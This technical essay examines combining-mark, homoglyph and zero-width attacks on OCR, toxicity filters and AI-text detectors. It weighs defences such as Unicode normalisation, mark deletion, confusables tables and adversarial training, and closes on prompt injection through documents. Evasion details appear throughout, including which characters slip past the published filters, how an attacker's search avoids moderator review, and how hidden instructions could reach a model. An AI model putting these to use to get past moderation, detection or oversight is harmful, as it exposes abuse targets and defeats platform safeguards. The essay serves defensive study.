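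The attacker's search can make it less likely that a person reviews the marked text. Suppose a platform sends comments with a toxicity score between 0.3 and 0.7 to a moderator. An attacker who stops as soon as the score falls below 0.5 may end up at 0.48, so a moderator will see the comment and its strange accents. The published search keeps lowering the score until its last iteration, so it is more likely to get below 0.3 and avoid review.

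The odd look of the marked text can still help a moderator recognize an attack after the comment is published. The target may report the comment, or a moderator may find it in a random check. The moderator needs to see the comment as the user posted it, because a review screen that showed only the OCR output would hide the accents and display misspelled words.

The platform could also send every comment with unusual marks to a moderator. That might be manageable on an English-language forum, but for other languages the software would have to account for which marks are normal in each one. Otherwise it would send moderators a large share of all Vietnamese and Yoruba comments.

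A person who relies on a translation often can't read the original. A French reader who receives only the translated sentence doesn't see the marks that caused the error.

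## Unicode normalisation and mark removal

Deleting the dot from "p̣ay" before rendering the text leaves "pay", which is how a person would read it. Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting combining marks as the main defence against their own attack, and write that removing every code point from U+0300 to U+036F "fully mitigates" it.

Unicode normalisation doesn't remove combining marks, though many developers would try it because it already runs in a lot of software and sounds as if it should clean up odd accents. Normalising to a composed form such as NFC before filtering can merge a mark and its base letter into a single character, which a filter that deletes only combining marks will miss.

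### The four normal forms

Normalisation lets software tell when two different sequences of code points represent the same text. Unicode defines two degrees of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as the two encodings of é, should look and behave identically. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that share a meaning but may look different, such as ⁵ and 5, or the joined ﬁ and the separate letters f and i.

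The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes four normal forms:

- NFD splits every precomposed character into its base letter and marks.
- NFC splits characters in the same way, then recombines them wherever Unicode has a suitable precomposed character.
- NFKD splits characters as NFD does and also replaces compatibility characters with their plain equivalents, so ⁵ becomes 5.
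- NFKC does the same as NFKD, then recombines characters as NFC does.

After splitting, all four forms sort the marks on each letter into a fixed order. If someone types a D, a dot above and a dot below, sorting moves the dot below ahead of the dot above. NFC then joins the D and the dot below into Ḍ (U+1E0C). The dot above stays separate, because Unicode has no single character for a D with both dots.

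The last example in this table, an old-fashioned long s with a dot below, comes from Moe and Roald:

| Text | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 |
| p̣ | U+0070 U+0323 | U+0070 U+0323 | U+0070 U+0323 | U+0070 U+0323 |
| ﬁ | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+0066 U+0069 | U+0066 U+0069 |
| ſ̣ | U+017F U+0323 | U+017F U+0323 | U+0073 U+0323 | U+1E63 |

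No Unicode normalisation form removes accents. NFC and NFKC may absorb a mark into a precomposed letter, but the letter still appears with its accent. A text's normal form must be equivalent to the text, and u is neither canonically equivalent nor compatibility equivalent to ũ. NFKC and NFKD can even add a combining mark, because they turn the free-standing accent ´ (U+00B4) into a space followed by U+0301.

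Normalisation alone gives almost no protection to a system that renders its input. Canonically equivalent texts should look the same, so the OCR program should receive the same image with or without NFC. But a font may contain a specially drawn ũ and place a separate combining tilde slightly differently, in which case NFC would shift a few pixels. An attacker who queries the real system would then find marks that work after NFC.

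### "Ugly" with two accents

Suppose an attacker puts a tilde on the u of "ugly" and a circumflex on the g. They can type the accents as combining marks (U+0303 and U+0302), which makes six code points, or use the precomposed letters ũ (U+0169) and ĝ (U+011D), which makes four. In the table, "delete" means deleting every code point from U+0300 to U+036F.

| Steps | Result for combining marks | Result for precomposed letters |
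|---|---|---|
| NFC | ũĝly, four code points | ũĝly, four code points |
| NFD | ũĝly, six code points | ũĝly, six code points |
| Delete | ugly | ũĝly |
| Delete, then NFC | ugly | ũĝly |
| NFC, then delete | ũĝly | ũĝly |
| NFD, then delete | ugly | ugly |

If NFC runs before the filter, it merges the letters and their marks into the single characters ũ and ĝ, leaving the filter nothing to delete. A developer could easily make this mistake without knowing it. The World Wide Web Consortium recommends NFC for all web content, so another part of the system may have normalised a comment before it reaches the filter.

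NFC leaves some marks separate, where a filter can still find them. Unicode has no precomposed q with a tilde, for example, so that tilde stays separate, as does any mark on a space. An attacker whose text passes through NFC before the filter would therefore have fewer marks to choose from. The search in *When Vision Fails* could put any of 73 marks on a g, but Unicode has precomposed forms for only seven accents on a small g and for none on a q. The published experiments don't show whether that leaves enough choice to fool an OCR program. Simple accents were enough to damage the text models that Eger and colleagues attacked.

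NFD followed by deletion is the only order in the table that recovers "ugly" from both encodings. It also works best as the last step before rendering, because joining two normalised pieces of text can produce unnormalised text. If one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex, the accent attaches to the "a" only when the program joins the pieces.

### What the published filter catches

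The filter deletes all 73 marks that the attack in *When Vision Fails* used. The attack only inserts marks, so deleting them restores the original text exactly, provided the original had no combining marks of its own. Every candidate in the attacker's search would then produce the same output and get the same score, so the search could not make progress.

Boucher and colleagues report no experiment with the filter, but there is little need to test it against this particular attack. The toxicity classifier should return to the accuracy it had on unmarked comments, however many of these marks the attacker adds. This assumes that the defender receives encoded text and not a scanned page.

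An attacker who knows about the filter can look for characters it misses, most obviously precomposed letters. NFD closes this gap for any letter that decomposes. To keep old normalised text valid, the Unicode Consortium guarantees that a string's normal form won't change between versions that include all its characters. For example, if Unicode later added a single character for Q with a caron, NFC would still leave the existing two-character sequence unchanged.

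NFD doesn't decompose some letters that look as if they contain a mark, such as ø, ł and đ, so deleting combining marks leaves them unchanged. *Just so story*, an email in the Unicode Consortium's archive, explains that Unicode's original architects decided in about 1991 which letters would decompose. They let a letter decompose if its mark was clearly detached, or if the mark was attached at the edge in a predictable place, as a cedilla is. They treated letters with bars or slashes through them, or with various hooks and curls, as letters in their own right.

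The attack's marks include U+0338, a long slash through the letter. The filter turns an o with this slash back into a plain o. If the attacker types ø instead, which looks much the same, the filter leaves it unchanged. A developer has to write a separate rule to replace ø with o.

The filter also covers only one of the five blocks of combining marks that Boucher and colleagues list in their references. The others begin at U+1AB0, U+1DC0, U+20D0 and U+FE20. The filter's range contains at most 112 marks, so it misses at least 144 of the 256 that Boucher and colleagues count. The missed marks include U+20DD, which draws a circle around a character.

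How much this gap helps an attacker depends on the font. The researchers found no supported marks from the other four blocks in Arial Unicode MS, so that font might draw marks from those blocks only as placeholder symbols. A font with wider coverage, such as the Unifont used in *Bad Characters*, gives the attacker more marks to use.

Even a filter for all five blocks would miss the marks that belong to particular scripts, such as Hebrew vowel points, which an attacker can also put on Latin letters. A more complete filter would use each character's Unicode category. Unicode has three categories of mark: nonspacing marks (Mn), which take up no width of their own; enclosing marks (Me), such as the circle; and spacing marks (Mc), which take up width. Many programs delete only Mn, which leaves the circle in place.

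### What deletion costs

Boucher and colleagues acknowledge that a service can't ban accents from its inputs without breaking support for other languages. They argue that a model can often do without accents internally, because in many settings accents don't carry the basic meaning.

Removing combining marks is reasonable for English, but a mark's code point doesn't indicate what the mark does. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an acute accent makes a separate letter in some languages and marks stress, vowel length or tone in others. In all of them, the accent is encoded as U+0301 unless the writer uses a precomposed character.

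The damage depends on which rule a developer chooses. This table compares four rules, each followed by NFC to recombine any remaining letters and marks. Letters are precomposed where possible unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Text | Delete U+0300–U+036F | NFC, then delete U+0300–U+036F | NFD, then delete U+0300–U+036F | NFD, then delete every mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| café | café | café | cafe | cafe |
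| café, typed with U+0301 | cafe | café | cafe | cafe |
| Yoruba ọkọ̀ (vehicle) | ọkọ | ọkọ | oko | oko |
| Vietnamese đường (road) | đường | đường | đuong | đuong |
| a ≠ b | a ≠ b | a ≠ b | a = b | a = b |
| Japanese が (ga) | が | が | が | か (ka) |
| Hindi हिन्दी (Hindi) | हिन्दी | हिन्दी | हिन्दी | हनद |

Deleting combining marks without normalising first spares most French and German text because it misses precomposed letters, but an attacker can use those letters to evade it. Decomposing the text with NFD before deletion catches them, but also strips the accents from honest users' text. No normal form avoids this trade-off, since an attacker's é and a French writer's é can be the same code point.

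Simple deletion also treats languages unequally. Yoruba writes some vowels with both a dot below and a tone mark, and Unicode has no precomposed letters for these combinations. The filter therefore removes the tone mark from ọkọ̀, leaving ọkọ ("husband"), but keeps precomposed French accents.

Removing marks after NFD turns "a ≠ b" into "a = b". Unicode treats ≠ as an equals sign with a long slash through it, so NFD splits the symbol and the filter deletes the slash. A translator or question-answering system would then receive the opposite of what the user wrote. NFKC and NFKD cause a similar problem with superscripts by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying these two forms blindly to arbitrary text and compares them to converting everything to capital letters, which is useful for some comparisons but loses information.

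Deleting every mark does the most harm in Indian scripts. A Devanagari consonant includes a short "a" unless a sign changes it, and Unicode encodes the vowel signs as combining marks. The word हिन्दी consists of three consonants, two vowel signs and a sign that cancels the "a" after the "n". Deleting all three marks leaves only the consonants, which a reader would pronounce roughly as "hanada". Deleting only nonspacing marks gives हिनदी, or "hinadi", because both vowel signs in this word are spacing marks. That rule would still delete the Hindi vowel signs that are nonspacing.

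The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) spells out the Malayalam word for "eyewitness", which has 11 code points. Five are consonants, five are marks, and one is an invisible character that stops two consonants from joining. A filter that deleted marks and invisible characters would remove six of the 11 code points.

### Narrower rules

A developer can limit the damage by applying NFD and then deleting a mark only if its base letter is Latin. The program has to check the base letter because most of the marks in the attack aren't specific to one script. This rule keeps Hindi and Japanese intact, as well as the Russian letter й, which NFD splits into и and a curved mark (U+0306) that falls within the deleted range. It still strips the marks from French, Vietnamese and Yoruba.

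An attacker could get around the rule by replacing a Latin a with a Cyrillic а and putting the mark on that. The program would leave the mark in place because its base is Cyrillic. A rule based on script therefore also needs to handle homoglyphs.

Rules based on language can be more precise. The Unicode Consortium suggests using published lists of each language's letters to check whether at least one language uses all the characters in a text. This is weak protection on its own, since "Úglỳ" would pass because every letter in it occurs in Vietnamese. A German forum would do better to check against German and keep only the accented letters ä, ö and ü, though an attacker could still use those three. Domain name registries can go further by using a standard format to limit accents to listed combinations.

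Security advice often includes limits on stacked marks, but they address a different problem from attacks on text models. The Unicode Consortium suggests rejecting text with more than four nonspacing marks in a row, or with the same nonspacing mark twice in a row. It recommends the same limits for the display name in an email address. Another Unicode rule, for programs that process text in small pieces, caps a run of marks at 30 so that nobody can force a program to hold 10,000 marks in memory while sorting them.

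The email industry group M3AAWG (2016) is stricter, advising mail services to reject a message if the sender's address contains several nonspacing marks in a row. Its example is an address with ä followed by an unnecessary second pair of dots. A program that counts marks before decomposing the text would find only one, since the other is part of the precomposed ä. If it counts after NFD, it finds two, but it also finds two in the ordinary Vietnamese letter ờ. The rule against repeating the same mark rejects the suspicious address and accepts the Vietnamese letter.

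These limits work against the tall stacks of Zalgo text but do little against a combining-mark attack. Five marks on five different letters form runs of one, which even the strictest limit allows. An attacker with a budget of five marks would exceed the limit of four only by putting them all on the same letter.

A service can restrict where it uses the stripped text instead of narrowing the rule. A forum could store and display each comment as the user wrote it and send only a stripped copy to the toxicity filter. Readers would see every accent, and the only remaining harm would be the filter's mistakes on stripped text. For example, stripping turns the Spanish word "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), which the filter might flag as rude.

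The forum could reduce the risk of missing abuse by having the filter score each comment with and without its combining marks and acting on the higher score. An attacker would then have to fool the filter on both versions. This would also produce more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless comments in each version, it would flag between 2% and 4% overall.

A search engine can also work from stripped copies, as long as it strips queries the same way. Translation is harder because the translator needs the accents to choose the right words. Boucher and colleagues recommend adversarial training where deleting the marks would hurt the model.

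### Why homoglyphs need a separate table

All four normalisation forms leave the Cyrillic а (U+0430) unchanged, because Unicode defines it as a separate letter with no equivalence to the Latin a. Deleting marks doesn't help either, because the letter has none, so converting it to the Latin a requires a table of replacements.

Unicode publishes such a table, the confusables list, in its technical standard UTS #39. To compare strings under the standard, a program converts each one to NFD, removes invisible characters, replaces every remaining character with its listed representative, and applies NFD again. The result is called a skeleton, and two left-to-right strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. "Paypal" in Latin letters and a version with two Cyrillic а's have the same skeleton, so a registry could refuse the imitation.

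A skeleton is meant for comparing strings, not for reading. The list replaces the digit 1 with a small l, so account number 1234 becomes "l234". This is harmless in a comparison because both strings are changed the same way, but a translator that received the skeleton would get the wrong account number. The standard says the mappings should "definitely not" be used to normalise identifiers such as usernames. Skeletons also keep combining marks, sometimes in altered form, so they don't stop a combining-mark attack.

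The order of the steps also matters. Cyrillic has a precomposed ӑ (U+04D1), which looks like a Latin ă. If a program replaces homoglyphs first, it will probably miss ӑ if its table is short. NFD then splits the letter, the filter deletes the breve, and a Cyrillic а reaches the model. Replacing homoglyphs after deleting the marks avoids this.

### Two tests of cleaning in 2026

The best recent measurements of such cleaning come from tests of AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Students and others sometimes add invisible characters or homoglyphs to AI-written text to avoid detection. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors and altered the human texts as well as the AI-written ones. They set each detector to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

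The cleaning program removed zero-width characters, replaced homoglyphs using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. In one configuration it also collapsed repeated spaces. The texts came from RAID, a public benchmark that includes eleven kinds of alteration, and from a second benchmark, DetectRL.

The program almost completely undid the zero-width attack. One detector, which scores a text by how predictable its words are, flagged 98.5% of human texts with zero-width characters as AI-written before cleaning and 1.0% after. On RAID, cleaning exactly restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters, and every detector detected about as many AI texts as it had before the attack. For homoglyphs, detection recovered to 86–104% of its normal level, depending on the detector.

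Shill and Nandi then replaced their short table with the full UTS #39 list, which has 1,861 mappings to basic English characters. On RAID, the full list reversed 99.9% of the substituted characters, barely more than the short table's 99.3%, but it also altered 15.3% of the unattacked texts, compared with 2.8%. The full list caused four of the nine detectors to wrongly flag more unattacked human texts, while the short table caused no increase for any detector.

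The short table had an advantage on RAID because it covered nearly all the characters that RAID's homoglyph attack uses. On DetectRL, it reversed only 61.8% of the substitutions, while the full list reversed 98.0%. An attacker who knew the table could choose characters it lacks. The study therefore supports using a small table more strongly against known attacks than against attackers who adapt.

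Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, asked whether a developer should clean the training data, the texts that the finished detector receives, or both. They trained versions of one detector that differed in these choices and submitted them to RAID's hidden test of 672,000 texts, whose labels they never saw. These are the results for the simpler version of the detector, set to flag 1% of human texts:

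| Training texts | Texts in the test | AI texts detected, all kinds | AI texts detected, unaltered only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.57% | 96.98% |
| Cleaned | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.52% | 95.44% |

Cleaning the test texts improved detection with either kind of training. Cleaning the training texts made detection worse, because it turned many attacked examples into exact copies of the originals, which the researchers' software discarded. In one sample this removed 35.4% of the RAID texts. The remaining texts contained no homoglyph or zero-width attacks, so a detector trained on them did badly on uncleaned texts with those attacks.

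Almost all of the difference came from those two attacks. On uncleaned test texts, the detector trained on cleaned text caught 11.05% of AI texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Mady and colleagues compare these figures with 96.98% for both attacks on cleaned test texts, but that score appears to belong to the detector trained on raw text, so the comparison changes both the training data and the test texts. For the detector trained on raw text, cleaning the test texts still raised detection from 85.78% to 96.98% for homoglyphs and from 73.80% to 96.98% for zero-width spaces.

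The harm from cleaning the training texts is less certain if the developer also cleans the texts that the detector receives later. The gap is then only about two percentage points, while three training runs that differed only in their random starting point varied by more than 10 points. The 14-point gap on raw test texts is harder to attribute to chance.

Neither study tested combining marks, because neither benchmark includes such an attack. Shill and Nandi's cleaning program would probably fail against one, since NFKC would keep the marks or merge them into precomposed letters. Mady and colleagues' program applies NFKD, deletes nonspacing marks and then applies NFC, so it should turn both encodings of "ũĝly" back into "ugly". It would not remove enclosing marks, and it would leave ø unchanged unless the homoglyph table includes it.

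Both studies also used only English text, where this kind of cleaning does the least harm. In Persian, a single zero-width character can be the only difference between the word for "a letter" and the word for "names", and both programs would delete it.

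## Adversarial training and newer models that read text as images

Deleting combining marks before rendering defeats the published attack, but it damages text in many languages and doesn't work on scanned pages. A model that read marked text as people do would avoid both problems. It would read "p̣ay" as "pay" and still distinguish "ano" from "año". A developer could try to train such a model, or try a newer one that may already read this well.

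### Training on marked text

Adversarial training shows a model attacked inputs, each paired with the output that would be correct for the original. For a toxicity filter, one round works like this:

1. The program takes a comment and its correct label.
2. A search finds marks that make the current filter mislabel the comment.
3. The program adjusts the filter's weights so that the marked version gets the correct label.
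4. The search starts again on the adjusted filter, because the old marks may no longer work.

Let *A*ₖ(*s*) be the set of texts that an attacker can make by adding at most *k* marks to *s*. If *f* is the model and *L* measures how far its output is from the correct output *y*, training looks for the weights that minimise

average over all (*s*, *y*) of max *L*(*f*(*s′*), *y*), where *s′* ranges over *A*ₖ(*s*).

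Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it has to search for the worst marks for each text. With the published settings, a search takes at least 352 model calls per text, so one pass through 100,000 comments would take about 35 million calls. Adding random marks takes almost no computation by comparison, but it prepares the model for typical marks, not the worst ones.

It makes more sense to train the OCR program than the text model, because if the OCR program turns "Pic" into "Pig", the text model receives an ordinary word and has little chance of recovering the original. The training data is easy to produce, since a program can add combining marks to any number of sentences and render them as images, with the original sentences as the correct answers. Hugging Face's retrained version of TrOCR takes this approach to Zalgo text.

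Boucher and colleagues warn in *When Vision Fails* that adversarial training can teach a model to read text that people can't, or to ignore changes that matter to people.

Both problems arise because *A*ₖ(*s*) differs from *R*(*s*), the set of texts that people read as *s*. With Spanish data, the program might add a tilde to "ano" and train the model to read the resulting "año" as "ano". After enough such examples, the model would ignore the tilde. Removing marks does the same harm, but the cause is easier to find in a line of code than in a model's weights. The program could use a dictionary to exclude marked versions that form another word, though the dictionary would lack many names and slang terms.

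A model's ability to read text that people can't seems less serious in a toxicity filter, where blocking an insult covered by so many combining marks that nobody could read it does little harm. It matters more in an assistant that reads documents on someone's behalf, because an attacker could write instructions that the model can read but that look like scribble to the person.

Training can greatly improve how a recent model reads difficult text. In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, to read text that people can make out but software often misses, such as letters built from dots or words blended into AI-generated pictures. One copy of the model received the original image. A second copy received the correct answer and a version of the image that had been resized, stretched, rotated, flipped or compressed to make the text easier to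 read. The first copy learned to match the second's predictions. A later training stage rewarded the model for finding and reading the right text.

On questions about 383 test images, accuracy rose from 29.8% to 57.1%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.2%, Kimi-K3 35.0% and GPT-5.1 26.5%. The gains varied a lot between kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blended into an AI-generated picture | 5.7% | 82.9% |
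| Letters built from symbols | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| Covered by a pattern | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Low contrast | 45.7% | 42.9% |
| Stylised letters | 30.0% | 26.7% |

Stylised letters are probably the closest of these to marked text, and training didn't help with them. The score fell slightly, although a single image may account for the drop. On SmuggleBench, an older collection of hidden text, the average rose only from 13.3% to 17.1%. The model seems to have learned to handle particular tricks more than to read like a person.

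The method might work better against combining marks than these results suggest. The second copy, the teacher, could see the same sentence rendered without its marks, which is about the easiest version possible. But Cao and colleagues tested on fixed images, whereas an attacker who could query the retrained model would look for marks that still worked.

### Visual input and random noise

Some researchers have changed the model's input instead of training the model on attacked examples. Salesky and colleagues had already shown that a model can translate images of text despite noise that ruins tokenized text, and two projects from 2025 extended the idea to language models.

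In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small vision-language model, on about 658,000 instructions rendered as images. They called the resulting system SeeTok and tested it on images of altered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. One alteration added accents to 20%, 40% or 60% of the letters, such as ĉ for c, using accents that Eger and colleagues had picked by hand. SeeTok lost less accuracy than the same model with ordinary text input, and the difference grew with the share of altered letters. Xing and colleagues plot these losses without giving the numbers.

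Without noise, however, SeeTok answered only 52.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.9% for the text version. Guessing among four options scores about 25%, so the text version could fall roughly 37 points before reaching chance, and SeeTok only 28. SeeTok could therefore have lost less accuracy and still answered fewer questions correctly, at least at the lightest noise level.

SeeTok's small font size may also explain some of its resistance. The program drew the text at 7 pixels, which leaves perhaps a single pixel for an accent, so accents may have been nearly invisible. This would help against accents above a letter, but less against a slash through one.

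Changing to a font that wasn't in SeeTok's training data barely affected its MMLU score, which was 52.9% in Arial and 52.4% in Georgia. This is encouraging for clean text, but the test didn't include combining marks.

Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, built a model that reads words as images and outputs ordinary tokens. They draw each token as a separate image of 50 by 20 pixels, using smaller type for longer words. A single layer turns the pixels into a vector that replaces the usual token embedding. The rest of the model follows Llama's design. For comparison, they trained a similar model with normal token embeddings on the same books and Wikipedia articles.

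They replaced random letters in English passages with similar-looking characters and measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts the next token. If the model gives the *n* correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A perplexity of 139 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 139 tokens.

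| Letters replaced | Pixel model | Token model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 139 | 269 |
| 10% | 185 | 18,581 |
| 20% | 242 | 46,543 |
| 30% | 311 | 63,840 |
| 50% | 485 | 79,457 |

Both models had a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,001. With a fifth of the letters replaced, the token model did worse than that because it gave high probability to the wrong tokens.

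The contrast is so large partly because the test was easier for the pixel model. Altered letters normally change how a tokenizer divides a sentence, so "day" with a Cyrillic а might become two or three fragments, each with its own picture. Yang and colleagues assumed that the division stayed the same and drew the altered letters inside the original tokens. The pixel model was therefore given the original token boundaries, which it wouldn't have in use. It probably also had to predict the original tokens, while the token model had to predict the unusual fragments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave the problem for later work.

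As noise increased in the sentiment test, the pixel model's accuracy in judging whether film reviews were positive fell about half as much as the token model's. Visual input therefore seems to help with random noise, but much less than the perplexity scores suggest.

### Why fewer marks can do more damage

Like the noise tests of Salesky and colleagues, replacing half the letters measures the average result rather than the worst one, though it looks like a harder test than adding five marks.

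Suppose two models each read 99% of texts correctly in a test with random marks. The first fails on every marked version of 1% of the texts and on no version of the rest. The second fails on 1% of the marked versions of every text. An attacker who makes 352 independent tries per text would defeat the first model on 1% of texts and the second on about 97%.

A random test can distinguish these models only if it includes many marked versions of each text and reports the worst result. Neither SeeTok's average losses nor the pixel model's perplexity is a worst-case result of this kind. The German-to-English model attacked in 2023 shows the risk, since its design had handled random noise well but did not withstand a search for damaging inputs.

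### Models that rewrite what they read

Newer OCR systems often use a vision-language model, which, like TrOCR, relies on expectations about language as well as on the image. An idealised reader of this kind would choose the word *w* with the highest value of

*P*(image | *w*) × *P*(*w* | context).

The first factor measures how well the word fits the picture, and the second measures how likely the word is at that point in the sentence. Real models don't calculate the factors separately, but they make a similar trade-off.

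For example, an attacker might add marks to the last word of the comment "Your house is ugly". If the image fits "iigly" four times as well as "ugly", but "ugly" is 1,000 times as likely after "Your house is", the reader would choose "ugly" by 250 to 1 and the attack would fail. This preference for likely words can also cause mistakes. The reader would misread the surname "Marla" as "Maria" if the image fit "Marla" twice as well but "Maria" was 20 times as common.

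In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour with FaithC4, a set of 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters in each document, rendered the page clearly and asked 15 systems to transcribe it. In the English documents, they scrambled the letters inside words, replaced letters at random, or replaced them with lookalikes made of plain, unaccented letters, such as "rn" for "m".

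Their main measure was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words per 100 words in the text. The table gives the increase in this rate for some of the systems on English pages. The last column shows the share of errors on scrambled words in which the system wrote the original word instead.

| System | Type | Increase with scrambled words | Increase with lookalikes | Errors that restored the original |
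|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Traditional OCR | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Vision-language model for OCR | 0.61 | 0.84 | 16.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Vision-language model for OCR | 3.42 | 2.48 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General vision-language model | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General vision-language model | 1.94 | 1.98 | 24.0% |
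| Qwen3-VL-4B | General vision-language model | 3.31 | 3.04 | 31.3% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General vision-language model | 6.90 | 6.77 | 46.4% |

Traditional OCR stayed closest to the altered text overall, with increases below 0.8 points. Increases for vision-language models built for OCR ranged from 0.1 to 3.4 points, and most general models did worse. Gemini 3 Flash was as faithful as traditional OCR, so a language model can transcribe text without rewriting it.

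The figures in the last column must be shares of each model's errors, although Lee and colleagues describe them as shares of all the altered words. olmOCR made errors on only 4.8% of scrambled words, so it restored about 2.8% of all such words. Rewriting was a common kind of error for most models, but it happened rarely.

These scores also measure nearly the opposite of what a toxicity filter needs. FaithC4 penalizes a model for correcting "prbolem" to "problem". That correction would help a filter, though not a lawyer transcribing evidence.

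A separate test measured how often Qwen3-VL-4B restores the original word. The researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked the model to read it. When the word contained lookalikes, the model copied it exactly 62.8% of the time and restored the original 6.0% of the time. In another 24.8% of cases, it gave something within two letters of the altered word. The model restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more.

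In this test, near misses, which are what an attacker wants, were about four times as common as restorations. Combining marks should still be easier to undo than these changes, because the original letter stays in place under the mark.

Altering some words also made the model misread others on the same page. Qwen3-VL-4B normally misread 0.4% of words. On pages with lookalikes, it misread 4.3% of the altered words and 2.9% of the others. Only about one word in 13 was altered, so roughly nine in ten of the misread words were unaltered. If combining marks have a similar effect, an attacker may be able to make a model misread a word by marking only other words on the page.

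Instructions can change how much a model rewrites. When Lee and colleagues told two Qwen models to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing, the extra errors fell by about 30% to 50%. A toxicity filter might do better with the opposite instruction, to write what the author evidently meant, but the researchers didn't test that.

### How much comes from the image

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how well OCR systems read when they can't guess from context. They rendered 112 pages of ordinary English, then replaced the words with random letters, keeping the pages the same length. Much of the study concerns DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses a page into a small number of visual tokens before its language model writes the transcript. Its Tiny mode uses the fewest tokens of the three modes covered here.

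| System | Precision on English | Precision on random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% |

The drop in performance from about 90% to 20% without linguistic support, reported in the paper's abstract, applies only to the Tiny mode. With more visual tokens, DeepSeek-OCR read far more of the random text, though still much less than PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that finds text and recognises it in separate steps.

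Random letters are an extreme test, because text with combining marks still consists of real sentences and a model can use the context. The results are more relevant to text where context doesn't help, such as a name or a code. They also suggest that using fewer visual tokens makes a system rely more on guessing from context.

In a study of Ancient Greek and Arabic, Karamolegkou and colleagues found that all five vision-language models they tested were less faithful than traditional OCR. In their heaviest test, they shuffled the letters of each sentence across its words. The vision-language models' typical character error rate rose by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic, while that of traditional OCR rose by no more than about 6 points in either language.

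Greek is especially relevant because its older spelling uses many accents. On scans of real books, errors in accents and similar details made up 37% to 57% of the vision-language models' mistakes, compared with 16% to 17% for traditional OCR. The vision-language models also made more of these errors per 1,000 words, between 56 and 224, compared with about 18 and 42 for the two traditional systems.

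This weakness with accents could help defend against combining-mark attacks, because a model that misreads accents but gets the base letters right may still pass the correct word to an English toxicity filter. Qwen3-VL-2B's character error rate on the Greek scans fell from 8% to 4% when the researchers ignored accents. An attacker would have to find marks that make the model misread the letters themselves.

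### Whether rewriting helps the defender

Two DeepSeek-OCR outputs reported by Liang and colleagues show why it is hard to rely on rewriting. The model correctly read "ayreadl" as "already", but it read "eepetadr", a shuffled version of "repeated", as "expected". Both outputs are ordinary English words, so a reader who sees only the transcript cannot tell that one is wrong.

Rewriting probably helps most with common words in predictable sentences. Many insults fit this description, so a model that predicts words well from context might restore "ugly" where TrOCR's output was unrecognisable. If the restoration were correct, the developer also wouldn't need to delete marks in advance, which matters for scans and for languages that need accents.

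The case against rewriting is strongest where the exact text matters. Lee and colleagues tested models on finding ten-character product codes in 150 real documents. Systems that transcribed the page and passed the text to a language model had a median F1 score of 93.5%. Models that searched the images directly had a median of 68.6%, although the best of them, Qwen3.5-4B, reached 93.8%. Models can't use meaning to guess a product code, an account number or an unusual surname.

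A wrong guess is also hard to detect when it is a real word, because a spellchecker would accept it. When the vision-language models in the Greek and Arabic study misread the letters of a word, they were more likely than traditional OCR to produce another real word. In Arabic, 44.5% of their misreadings were real words, compared with 21.9% for Kraken, the best traditional system.

Correcting the transcript afterwards is no more dependable. Karamolegkou and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B rewrite each transcript without seeing the page. This improved results for four of the seven systems in Greek but worsened them for six in Arabic.

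An attacker can also exploit a model's tendency to choose the most plausible reading by searching for marks that make that reading wrong, such as one that makes "now" the likelier reading of "not". The search only has to succeed on some words, so rewriting might correct most random marks and still leave enough failures for it to find.

### Rendering text to limit prompt injection

Developers can also render text as images to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or other document in the hope that a model will follow them. A system could give the model the user's request as text and the untrusted document as an image, so that the model is less likely to treat the document's words as commands.

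SeeTok's results give this idea some support. Before extra training, Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 61.9% on MMLU when it received the questions as text and only 32.3% when it received them as images. Xing and colleagues argue that the model could read the images but struggled to treat the words in them as instructions. Their training raised the image score to 52.5%, so similar training would probably weaken the protection. A small model's low exam score is also only indirect evidence of how it would respond to malicious commands.

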